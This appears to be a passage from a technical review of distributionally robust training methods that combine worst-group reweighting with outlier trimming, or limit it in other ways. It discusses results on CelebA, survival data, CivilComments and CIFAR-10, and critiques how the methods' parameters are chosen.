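Zhai and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose when to stop training, keeping the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. They call this an oracle strategy because the methods are meant for cases where the groups are unknown. They also tried rules that need no group labels. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.005$.

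| Method | Chosen with group labels | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by lowest CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| CVaR with trimming | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 |
| Chi-square | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| Chi-square with trimming | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

When models were selected without group labels, ERM performed best under every selection rule, including a third that picked the model with the lowest trimmed CVaR. Trimming's worst-group accuracy fell from 72.2% to at most 45.4%. Training had produced a model that did well on the worst group, but none of the rules selected it.

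The equivalence for the zero-one loss explains part of this. Trimming the highest zero-one losses means discarding mistakes, so an error rate of $e$ above $\epsilon$ becomes $(e-\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$. This trimmed error rate still rises with $e$, and so does the worst-case error around it. With $\epsilon=1\%$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the trimmed CVaR is 0.45 for the earlier classifier A, which fails a whole 10% group, and 0.56 for B, which errs on 12% of every group, so A still has the lower trimmed CVaR. Validating with error rates therefore still selects the classifier with the highest average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues accept this conclusion and add that a provably better rule would need some prior knowledge about the groups.

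The labels also matter because the researchers tuned $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ by grid search for the best worst-group accuracy. Trimming adds a parameter to that search, which gives the trimmed methods more chances to reach a high score.

### Choosing the two parameters

In theory, $\epsilon$ should be at least the true contamination level and $\alpha$ should be the share of the smallest group, but the settings that worked best were quite different.

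On CelebA, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 images or 0.85% of the data. When the researchers varied $\alpha$ with $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.01, both trimmed methods did best at $\alpha=0.25$. At that value, CVaR guarantees a low loss only for groups that make up at least a quarter of the data. It can give blond men at most about 3.4% of the weight, four times their share of the data.

An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 trims about 1,630 images in each pass through the data, which is more than the number of blond men. If the blond men were the hardest images, the model would never learn from any of them. On CivilComments, the same setting trims more than twice as many comments as there are in the smallest group, the 1,003 toxic comments that mention one of the less common religions (0.4% of the data). Worst-group accuracy rose anyway, so the trimmed examples must have included many from outside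 these groups, though nobody checked which examples the method discarded.

When the researchers varied $\epsilon$ at $\alpha=0.2$, worst-group accuracy on CelebA peaked at 0.005 for both trimmed methods. They conjecture that outliers make up about 0.5% of the CelebA data. The peak could equally mark the point where dropping more valid minority images starts to hurt accuracy more than dropping more outliers helps, in which case it would be weak evidence of the true number of outliers.

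On COMPAS the best settings were $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.5$. From each batch of 128 people, the method drops the 25 with the highest loss and trains on the higher-loss half of the rest, ranked about 26th to 77th. It seems unlikely that a fifth of the records are wrong, so most of the people dropped were probably valid examples, as in the removal experiment. Trimming them may well improve average accuracy, but that gain would have little to do with correcting errors.

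A grid search also requires training a separate model for every combination of values. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) replace the grid search with a single two-level optimization. The lower level fits the last layer of a network by group DRO on the training data. The upper level adjusts the rest of the network and the robustness parameters to reduce the worst group's loss on validation data. They prove that the chosen parameters generalize about as well as those from an exhaustive search.

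Their parameters control how far group weights may move from equality, how much variation within each group the model must withstand, and which group each unlabeled example probably belongs to. None of these parameters is a trimming fraction. This approach reduces the work of tuning, but its upper level relies on group labels in the validation data, so it would not help an engineer who has no group labels.

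### Objections from robust statistics

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) raises three objections to DORO:

- The theorems describe the model that minimizes the DORO risk, but nobody has shown that the training algorithm finds it, or how long that would take.
- The guarantees rest on unusual assumptions.
- When there is no shift to guard against, they do not reduce to the classical guarantees for learning with outliers.

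The first objection is correct, and a small example shows how training can get stuck. Take ten measurements, six equal to 10 and four equal to 20, and trim 40% without any reweighting. The best prediction is 10, because trimming then removes all the 20s and leaves an error of zero. Now start at 18. The 10s have the highest losses, so trimming removes four of them, and the mean of the remaining six measurements is 16.7. At 16.7 the 10s still have the highest losses, so nothing changes from there on, and the squared error stays at 22. (The trimmed fraction is large to keep the example short.)

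Neural network training is rarely guaranteed to reach the minimum, whatever the objective, so the objection that DORO may not reach it applies almost equally to its competitors. The objection matters more for linear models, where ordinary and robust training do reach the minimum and trimmed training may not.

The main theorem assumes a bound on the moments of the fitted model's loss, which an engineer can't check before training. The formula for $g$ also shows that the error bound can be loose. Without a shift, $\alpha=1$ and the CVaR is the mean loss. Classical robust estimates of a mean have an error proportional to the standard deviation, but the DORO bound uses the root-mean-square loss, which can be large even when the losses do not vary. If every clean example had a loss of 5, a classical bound would allow no error, while the DORO bound at $\epsilon=0.01$ would allow an error of 1.0.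 This is a weakness of the analysis and may not reflect how the method performs.

The alternative in the same paper avoids these problems by replacing f-divergences with a Wasserstein distance that measures shifts in the inputs. It covers linear models with a convex loss whose slope is bounded, such as logistic regression. For these models, the robust problem equals ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the parameters. The algorithm solves it using a robust mean estimate wherever a gradient step needs an average over the data, and its error is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. The method protects well against small changes in the inputs, but its objective gives every clean example the same weight, so it does not raise the weight of a neglected group, which was the reason for using f-divergences.

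### Survival models

DORO sorts examples by their individual losses, so it needs a loss that belongs to one example at a time. Survival analysis, which predicts how long patients will live or machines will run, often lacks one. The standard Cox model gives each patient $i$ a risk score $f_\theta(x_i)$ and compares the score of every patient who dies with those of all patients still under observation at that time. With weights $q_i$ on the patients, its loss is

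$$\mathcal L(q,\theta)=-\sum_i q_i\,\delta_i\left[f_\theta(x_i)-\log\sum_{j:\,y_j\ge y_i}q_j\,e^{f_\theta(x_j)}\right].$$

Here $y_i$ is the time when observation of patient $i$ ended, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if the patient died then and 0 otherwise. Changing one patient's weight changes the terms of other patients, so there is no fixed list of losses to sort.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, keep the order of moves but replace sorting with two sets of weights. The optimist chooses weights $q'$, none of them more than $1/(1-\epsilon)$ times the original. The pessimist chooses weights $q$, none of them more than $q'_i/\alpha$:

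$$\min_\theta\;\min_{q'}\;\max_{q}\;\mathcal L(q,\theta)$$

When the loss is a weighted sum over examples, this is provably the same as trimming the top $\epsilon$ fraction of losses and applying CVaR to the rest, so it includes the CVaR version of DORO. "Robust learning via nested distributionally robust optimization" (Huang, Lei and Shi, 2026) independently proposes a nested formulation for such losses.

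For the Cox loss, the algorithm updates all three sets of variables in turn. It raises $q$ where that increases the loss, and it lowers $q'$ for patients whose weight has reached its limit and who would increase the loss most if that limit were higher. Lowering $q'_i$ tightens the limit on patient $i$'s weight, which gradually removes that patient from the training data. After several rounds, the algorithm takes a gradient step on the model.

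They first tested the method on simulated data with 3,000 training examples, 90% from a majority, 8% from a minority and 2% from an outlier distribution with reversed effects. They measured performance by the C-index, the chance that a model ranks two patients in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing. The ordinary Cox model reached about 0.55 on the worse-off group. Chi-square DRO and their own method without trimming both fluctuated heavily during training. With trimming, at $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, their method became stable and reached about 0.70, even though $\epsilon$ was two and a half times the true share of outliers.

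The next table shows the C-index on METABRIC, a set of breast cancer records with four clinical subgroups. The researchers altered the survival times of the training patients with the highest predicted risk, the top 2% for the linear models and the top 5% for the neural networks.

| Method | Linear: all patients | Linear: worst group | Neural: all patients | Neural: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
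| Standard Cox | 0.618 | 0.501 | 0.601 | 0.508 |
| Outlier-robust Cox | 0.665 | 0.562 | 0.635 | 0.545 |
| Chi-square DRO | 0.667 | 0.574 | 0.644 | 0.533 |
| Trimming and reweighting | 0.684 | 0.613 | 0.661 | 0.585 |

The combined method led in every column and kept its lead with larger networks. The worst-group figures had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.09 across ten runs, so the gaps are only moderately larger than the noise. On FLC, a second dataset, its worst-group lead over chi-square DRO was far smaller, at 0.631 against 0.626 with linear models. Its predicted survival probabilities on FLC were also less accurate than those of the standard Cox model, with an integrated Brier score (a squared error, where lower is better) of 0.119 against 0.100.

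These results are more persuasive than the CelebA ones because Kim and colleagues chose all settings by the loss in the tail of the validation data, without group labels. A similar rule had failed on CelebA, but the final measure there was accuracy. The C-index can improve with better risk scores even when no yes-or-no decision changes.

The artificial outliers favored the method, though. The researchers created them by inverting the risks that a fitted Cox model had predicted, so these patients contradict the model and almost by construction have the high losses that trimming removes. Trimming would miss a cluster of wrong records that the model can learn, because their loss would be low by the end of training.

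## Other ways to limit the worst-case reweighting

Trimming drops the highest losses before the adversary chooses its weights. Other methods keep every example and limit how much weight it can get, how large its loss can grow, or which distributions the adversary can pick. One family replaces the worst-case weights with best-case weights, which minimize the weighted loss.

The earlier set of 100 training points shows how some of these limits differ. The mislabeled point has a loss of 6, the nine minority points each have a loss of 1, and the 90 easy points each have a loss of 0.05. As before, a point's pull is its weight times the slope of its loss.

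| Objective | Weight on the mislabeled point | Weight on the minority | Mislabeled point's share of the pull | Minority's share of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1% | 9% | 9% | 51% |
| Kullback-Leibler, $\lambda=1$ (radius 3.03) | 77% | 5% | 95% | 4% |
| Same $\lambda$, weights capped at 5 | 5% | 20% | 24% | 59% |
| Same $\lambda$, losses capped at 2 | 6% | 19% | 0% | 77% |
| Same radius, losses capped at 2 | 72% | 21% | 0% | 97% |
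| Negative tilt, $\lambda=1$ | under 0.01% | 4% | 0.04% | 33% |

### Limits on the weights

CVaR's cap of $1/\alpha$ is already a limit of this kind. It bounds an outlier's influence without removing it.

An engineer can add a ceiling $c$ to the Kullback-Leibler adversary too. The worst-case weights are then

$$r_i=\min\big(c,\;A\,e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\big),$$

where $A$ makes them average 1. With $c=5$, the mislabeled point's weight falls from 77% to 5%, and the freed weight goes to the other points in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$. The minority ends up with 20%, about twice its share in ordinary training.

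As with CVaR, a lower ceiling gives less protection. A ceiling of 5 fully protects only groups that make up at least 20% of the data. Fully protecting a group with a 1% share requires a ceiling of 100, but then mislabeled examples that make up 1% of the data can receive all the weight.

Hanselle and colleagues limit the concentration of the weights as a whole. They measure it by the effective sample size,

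$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2},$$

which equals the number of examples when all weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight. For the Kullback-Leibler weights in the second row of the table, it is 1.7 out of 100. Their training procedure searches in each batch for the temperature that gives a chosen effective sample size.

Tuning led to very mild settings. On photographs, the strongest pessimistic tilt kept after tuning has an effective sample size of about 115 in a batch of 128. This limits any one image to 3.7% of the batch's weight, or 4.7 times its ordinary share, but it also prevents the adversary from putting all the weight on a group smaller than 90% of the batch. Stronger tilts did more harm than good on validation data.

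### Limits on the loss

The next option is to replace each loss with $\min(\ell_i, B)$. With $B=2$ and a fixed temperature of 1, the mislabeled point gets 6% of the weight but contributes nothing to the gradient, because small changes to the model do not affect its capped loss.

With a fixed radius, by contrast, the mislabeled point still has the highest loss and the adversary still has the same budget, so the adversary lowers its temperature and puts 72% of the weight on that point. That weight then has no effect on training. The remaining gradient comes almost entirely from the minority, so in this example the model still improves on the minority.

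The cap has to suit the task. With $B=0.9$, the nine minority points would also stop contributing to the gradient. In a task with 1,000 classes, an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 6.9 on every example, so a cap of 2 would leave it with no gradient at the start of training.

Any bounded loss also moves training closer to the extreme case of the zero-one loss, which counts all mistakes equally. With that loss, the equivalence theorem applies, so robust training returns the ordinary classifier. Bounding the loss therefore reduces outlier sensitivity but moves training toward the other form of over-pessimism.

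### Tilting in either direction

Tilted ERM covers both raising and suppressing high losses. Following Hanselle and colleagues, one can write it as

$$\pm\lambda\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\pm\ell_i/\lambda}\right).$$

With the plus sign, this is the fixed-temperature form of Kullback-Leibler DRO from an earlier section. With the minus sign, the weights are proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\lambda}$, so they shrink as the loss grows. Both versions approach the average loss as the temperature $\lambda$ rises. As the temperature falls to zero, the plus version approaches the largest loss and the minus version approaches the smallest.

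For cross-entropy, $e^{-\ell_i}$ is the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to the recorded label. At $\lambda=1$, the negative tilt therefore maximizes the average of $p_i$, or equivalently minimizes the average of $1-p_i$, a loss that never exceeds 1. By contrast, the positive tilt at the same temperature gave AdaBoost's exponential loss for two classes, which is one of the losses most sensitive to outliers.

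The mislabeled point gets almost no weight under the negative tilt, but the minority's weight also falls, from 9% in ordinary training to 4%. With two classes, an example's influence on training is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest at a probability of one half. A valid but rare example that the model gets badly wrong has almost no influence, so training does little to correct the error.

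### Taking the best case

The negative tilt is a special case of distributionally favorable optimization, the framework that Nan Jiang and Weijun Xie developed in 2024 for the optimistic approach described earlier. The set of allowed distributions determines the estimator. A cap on the weights leads to trimming, as before. Other sets allow data points to move and are defined by a transport distance, the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into another.

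Suppose the task is to estimate a typical value $\theta$ with the loss $\tfrac12(\xi-\theta)^2$, and the optimist may move each measurement $\xi$ at a price of $\kappa$ per unit of distance. Moving a measurement closer to $\theta$ pays off as long as it is more than $\kappa$ away. With $u=\xi-\theta$, the cost that remains is

$$\begin{cases}\tfrac12u^2 & \text{if } |u|\le\kappa,\\[2pt] \kappa|u|-\tfrac12\kappa^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

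This is Huber's classical robust loss. It behaves like the squared loss for small errors and limits the pull of a distant point to $\kappa$. For the earlier measurements, nine equal to 10 and one equal to 20, the estimate with $\kappa=1$ is 10.11, compared with 11 from ordinary training and 10 from trimming 10% of the data.

Optimism gives up the guarantee that made DRO attractive. The best-case loss is never above the ordinary average loss, so it doesn't bound the loss of any group. Classifier A from the earlier example misclassifies an entire group that makes up 10% of the data, while B is wrong on 12% of every group. If the optimistic objective can drop 10% of the data, A's error rate falls to zero and B's to 2.2%, so the objective ranks A above B.

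Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, raise two further objections to the favorable problem. It is non-convex, which makes it hard to solve at scale, and it came without a proof that its accuracy is the best possible. The review by Blanchet and colleagues partly answers the second objection by proving this for mean estimation, under the restrictions described earlier.

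One can also be optimistic about the labels alone. Label relaxation lets up to a fraction $a$ of each label's probability move to other classes and penalizes the model only for the remaining mismatch. Hanselle and colleagues show that this loss is the best case over a set of label distributions. Because each label can shift only by this small fraction, the method barely helps when the model confidently contradicts the label. At $a=0.1$, the mislabeled point's loss falls only from 6 to 5.1, and the loss is zero whenever the model gives the recorded label at least 90% probability. The method therefore mainly discourages overconfidence.

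### Limits on the allowed distributions

A pessimist can also rule out implausible distributions. If $\mathcal G$ is a class of well-behaved ones, the adversary solves

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal G,\;D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta)].$$

The class $\mathcal G$ could contain only resilient distributions, as defined earlier. Bounding the variance is enough to ensure resilience. If every distribution in $\mathcal G$ has a standard deviation of at most 1, a value ten units from the mean can have a probability of at most 1/101, so the adversary cannot concentrate its weight on that value. The restriction helps less against wrong labels, because a mislabeled photograph may look ordinary.

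Another way to limit the worst case is to tailor the set of allowed distributions to the loss. An integral probability metric measures the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the average value of any function in a chosen set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tailors such a metric to the loss. If each decision's average loss can be estimated accurately enough, the required radius shrinks at a rate of about $N^{-1/2}$, regardless of the data's dimension. The framework also allows for samples corrupted by outliers. The radius here accounts for errors in estimating the loss, which is a different goal from protecting a small group after a shift.

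#### Credal sets and the bulk of the data

A credal set is a convex set of plausible distributions, a notion from the theory of imprecise probability. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, use one to prepare for contamination at test time. An adversary that may replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of future data with anything would make the worst case infinite, as with the earlier confidence sets, so they confine it to a region $\mathcal B$ that holds the bulk of the data. With $P_{\mathcal B}$ for the data distribution within that region, the worst case is

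$$(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb E_{P_{\mathcal B}}[\ell]+\epsilon\max_{z\in\mathcal B}\ell(z).$$

The method learns the region in two steps. One part of the data determines a score, such as the distance from the center. The other part, with $m$ points, sets the highest score the region may include, so that with confidence $1-\delta$ the region misses at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the distribution. The smallest $\gamma$ that the method can guarantee is $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$, or 4.3% for 1,000 points and 95% confidence. The recommended value is slightly larger and leaves about ten of these points outside.

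An extreme point has no influence if it lies outside the region, but a point inside can receive the whole extra weight $\epsilon$. If the mislabeled example among the 100 points looks like the easy ones, it stays inside the region, and at $\epsilon=5\%$ its weight rises from 1% to about 6%.

Chen and colleagues explain how their set relates to two others. Theirs adds probability at the worst points. CVaR deletes probability at the lowest losses. A total variation ball, which allows any fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability to move, does both:

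$$(1-\epsilon)\,\text{CVaR}_{1-\epsilon}+\epsilon\max\ell$$

For the 100 points with $\epsilon=5\%$, the average loss of 0.195 rises to 0.20 with CVaR and to 0.49 with either of the other two sets.

The experiments use online comments from CivilComments and a linear classifier on fixed text features. The version tested combines the credal set with group DRO, so it needs group labels in training. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

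| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO, bulk of the data only | 76.8% | 45.3% |
| Group DRO with the credal set | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Filtering the data changed almost nothing, so the gain came from the extra weight on the worst comments. Trimming does the opposite, but it also helped on this dataset in 2021. The experiments used very different classifiers, and a linear one that gets only 2.2% of a group right probably has a high loss on many valid comments, which would make upweighting them more useful than it would be for a strong model.

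In another test, Chen and colleagues trained linear models on house prices in eastern California and tested them in the west. The average error was about \$107,000 with the credal set, \$123,000 with transport-based DRO, \$127,000 with ERM and \$130,000 with CVaR. In both tests they assume the training data are clean and the shift happens only afterward.

### Moving points as well as weights

Transport-based adversaries can move points, but even one outlier can distort the transport distance that limits them. Suppose someone types 1,010 instead of 10 in one of 100 measurements. Correcting this value moves the measurements by 10 units on average, so a transport ball around the data must have a radius of at least 10 to contain the clean data. With that radius, the adversary can also move every measurement by 10.

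Nietert and colleagues correct this by ignoring the most expensive fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability:

$$W^\epsilon(P,Q)=\min_{P':\,\text{TV}(P',P)\le\epsilon}W(P',Q)$$

Here $W$ is the ordinary transport distance and TV is the total variation distance. In the example, allowing 1% free movement makes the distance to the clean data zero. The learner then minimizes the worst-case loss over all distributions in a class $\mathcal G$ whose distance $W^\epsilon$ from the observed data is at most $\rho$.

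For losses with a bounded slope and clean data whose variance is at most 1 in every direction, they prove that the model's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most a multiple of $\rho+\sqrt{d\epsilon}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data and $\epsilon$ is the fraction of outliers. With 1% outliers, the second term is 0.1 in one dimension and 1 in a hundred dimensions. If the loss depends only on a few linear features, the number of features replaces $d$. They report better results than ordinary transport-based DRO on simple regression and classification tasks with contaminated data.

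A 2024 method by Wang, Shen, Zavlanos and Johansson measures distance with unbalanced transport, which does not require all the probability to be moved. It also subtracts a penalty informed by prior knowledge from the loss, to reduce the influence of contaminated points. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), the method outperformed both ordinary and outlier-robust transport methods in experiments but lacks an explicit bound on its estimation error.

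The holistic formulation of Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) resembles the two-layer confidence set described earlier. Its corruption layer uses a Prokhorov-type distance, which also lets every point move within a small neighborhood. Nietert and colleagues describe the formulation as computationally efficient and statistically reliable. As with the confidence set, an extreme point can still gain weight without assumptions about the clean data.

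#### What happens without a shift

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* argues that the outlier-robust transport method does not reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift. It raises a similar objection to DORO's guarantees. At $\rho=0$, the set contains every distribution within a total variation distance of $\epsilon$ from the contaminated data, including the clean distribution, but the adversary will choose a different one. The worst case is the combination of CVaR and the maximum loss given above. In the 100-point example with $\epsilon=5\%$, the adversary moves the weight of five easy points to the mislabeled one.

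For computation, Nietert and colleagues also limit the variance of the allowed distributions. The 2025 paper shows that as this limit loosens, the worst case at $\rho=0$ tends to plain CVaR at level $1-\epsilon$, which drops the lowest losses instead of suspicious high ones.

The argument is correct for an unrestricted set, but it is a weaker objection to the original method than it seems. The 2025 paper treats the variance limit as a computational aid, while Nietert and colleagues include the class $\mathcal G$ in their definition and say that an assumption of this kind is necessary. With a finite limit, distant outliers cannot gain much weight, and the error bound above still holds at $\rho=0$. The bound's dependence on the dimension is a more serious weakness. In classification, the variance limit also does little to stop the adversary from upweighting a mislabeled example with an ordinary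 input.

### Cleaning the data and handling the shift separately

The 2025 paper's own method, as the previous section mentioned, turns the shift into a penalty on the size of the parameters and uses robust averages against contamination. It assumes that an adversary replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data, and that after training the inputs move by an average distance of at most $\rho$ while the labels stay the same. For a linear model with parameters $w$ and a convex loss whose slope never exceeds $\zeta$, the worst case over such shifts is

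$$\mathbb E_{P_0}[\ell(w)]+\rho\,\zeta\,\|w\|,$$

where $P_0$ is the clean distribution and the norm depends on how one measures distance.

Each training step needs an average of the clean inputs, weighted by the slopes of their losses. The algorithm estimates this average from the contaminated data.

1. Compute the mean of these vectors and the direction in which they vary most.
2. Score each vector by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
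3. Lower the weights of the highest-scoring vectors in proportion to their scores.
4. Repeat until the total weight has dropped by about $2\epsilon$, and return the mean.

Searching for a direction with high variance reveals outliers that checking points one at a time would miss. In 100 dimensions, nearly all points from a standard normal distribution lie about 10 units from the center, so an outlier at that distance does not stand out. But if 5% of the data are outliers at one spot 10 units away, they raise the variance in their direction from 1 to 5.7, and the algorithm finds that direction.

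The solution's worst-case loss exceeds the best possible one by at most order $\sigma\zeta\sqrt\epsilon\,\|w^*\|$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the clean inputs in every direction and $w^*$ is the best solution. Reducing the contamination $\epsilon$ to a quarter halves this bound. The bound does not depend on the dimension, but the required sample size grows roughly like $d\log d/\epsilon$. The proof makes no assumption about the labels. A mislabeled example with an ordinary input may well survive the cleaning, but the bounded slope limits its influence.

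The method requires a loss with bounded slope, such as the logistic or hinge loss, which rules out the squared loss. This restriction is mild here, since a loss that grows faster than linearly has an infinite worst case over any such transport ball. The engineer must also choose $\epsilon$. The method does not cover neural networks, and the paper leaves other uncertainty sets to future work.

### A comparison on photographs and human preferences

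Hanselle and colleagues built a single training procedure that includes each robust method as an option with adjustable strength, so they could compare the methods under the same conditions. For the vision task, they trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on versions with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog. For reward modeling, they trained on people's judgments of which answer was more helpful and tested on judgments of which was more harmless.

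The table gives error rates in percent. The columns differ in the data used to choose each method's settings. Mixup trains on blends of two examples, input noise adds random noise to each example, and label smoothing moves a little probability from the labeled class to the other classes. The transport-based method trains on small worst-case changes to the inputs. The last row shows the best combination of methods on the validation data.

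| Method | Photos, clean validation | Photos, other corruptions | Photos, same corruptions | Preferences, helpfulness validation | Preferences, harmlessness validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1 | 25.1 | 25.1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Input noise | 25.0 | 22.4 | 20.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Mixup | 23.0 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 46.1 | 40.0 |
| Transport-based DRO | 19.5 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Kullback-Leibler tilt | 26.0 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
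| Label smoothing | 25.8 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Selected combination | 24.0 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 47.4 | 32.1 |

Transport-based DRO had the lowest error of any single method on photographs, and input noise had the lowest on preferences. The best method also depended on the measure. On photographs, Mixup had the best calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) when validated on clean data, while transport-based DRO had the best calibration when validated on other corruptions.

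Validation data mattered at least as much as the choice of method. When clean photographs were used for validation, the selected combination had an error of 24.0%, although transport-based DRO alone would have given 19.5%, because the clean data could not be used to tell which option would withstand the corruptions. When harmlessness judgments were used for validation, combining methods reduced the error on preferences to 32.1%, compared with 38.6% for the best single method.

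The Kullback-Leibler tilt, the only f-divergence method in the table, had almost no effect on its own. This is unsurprising for photographs, because reweighting clean pictures cannot produce a foggy one. The mild settings described earlier also left the adversary little freedom. The tilt looked more useful when combined with transport-based DRO. In one set of runs, the combination had an error of 17.3%, against 20.8% for transport-based DRO alone, though part of this gap may come from a difference in the strength of the transport component.

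Hanselle and colleagues let the search choose the direction of the tilt. On photographs, 12 of the 15 selected configurations that included a tilt were pessimistic, while on preferences, three of five were optimistic. The main photograph experiments had no added label noise, so pessimism carried little risk there, but people's preferences are often inconsistent. That would explain the difference, but five configurations are too few to establish it.

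Comparisons between training methods can mislead when every method trains for the same length of time. In a pilot study with 25% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, Mixup's error was 7.2 points lower than ERM's after 180 passes through the data. The gap shrank to 1.9 points when the researchers used validation data to choose the length of each run, so most of the apparent benefit came from training ERM for too long.

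They also tested the tilt on Waterbirds, where the shift does change how common each group is. Applied to the four labeled groups, a setting between ERM and the full worst case reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, against 76.6% for ERM and 79.7% for the exact form of group DRO. With three runs each, the difference between the last two settings of the tilt is too small to distinguish from noise.

Part of the exact form's weakness comes from small batches. The smallest group has so few images that about a fifth of the batches of 128 contain none of them. In those batches, the adversary puts its weight on the worst group present. A standard version of group DRO that carries its weights from batch to batch avoids this problem, and its worst-group accuracy was up to 1.7 points higher.
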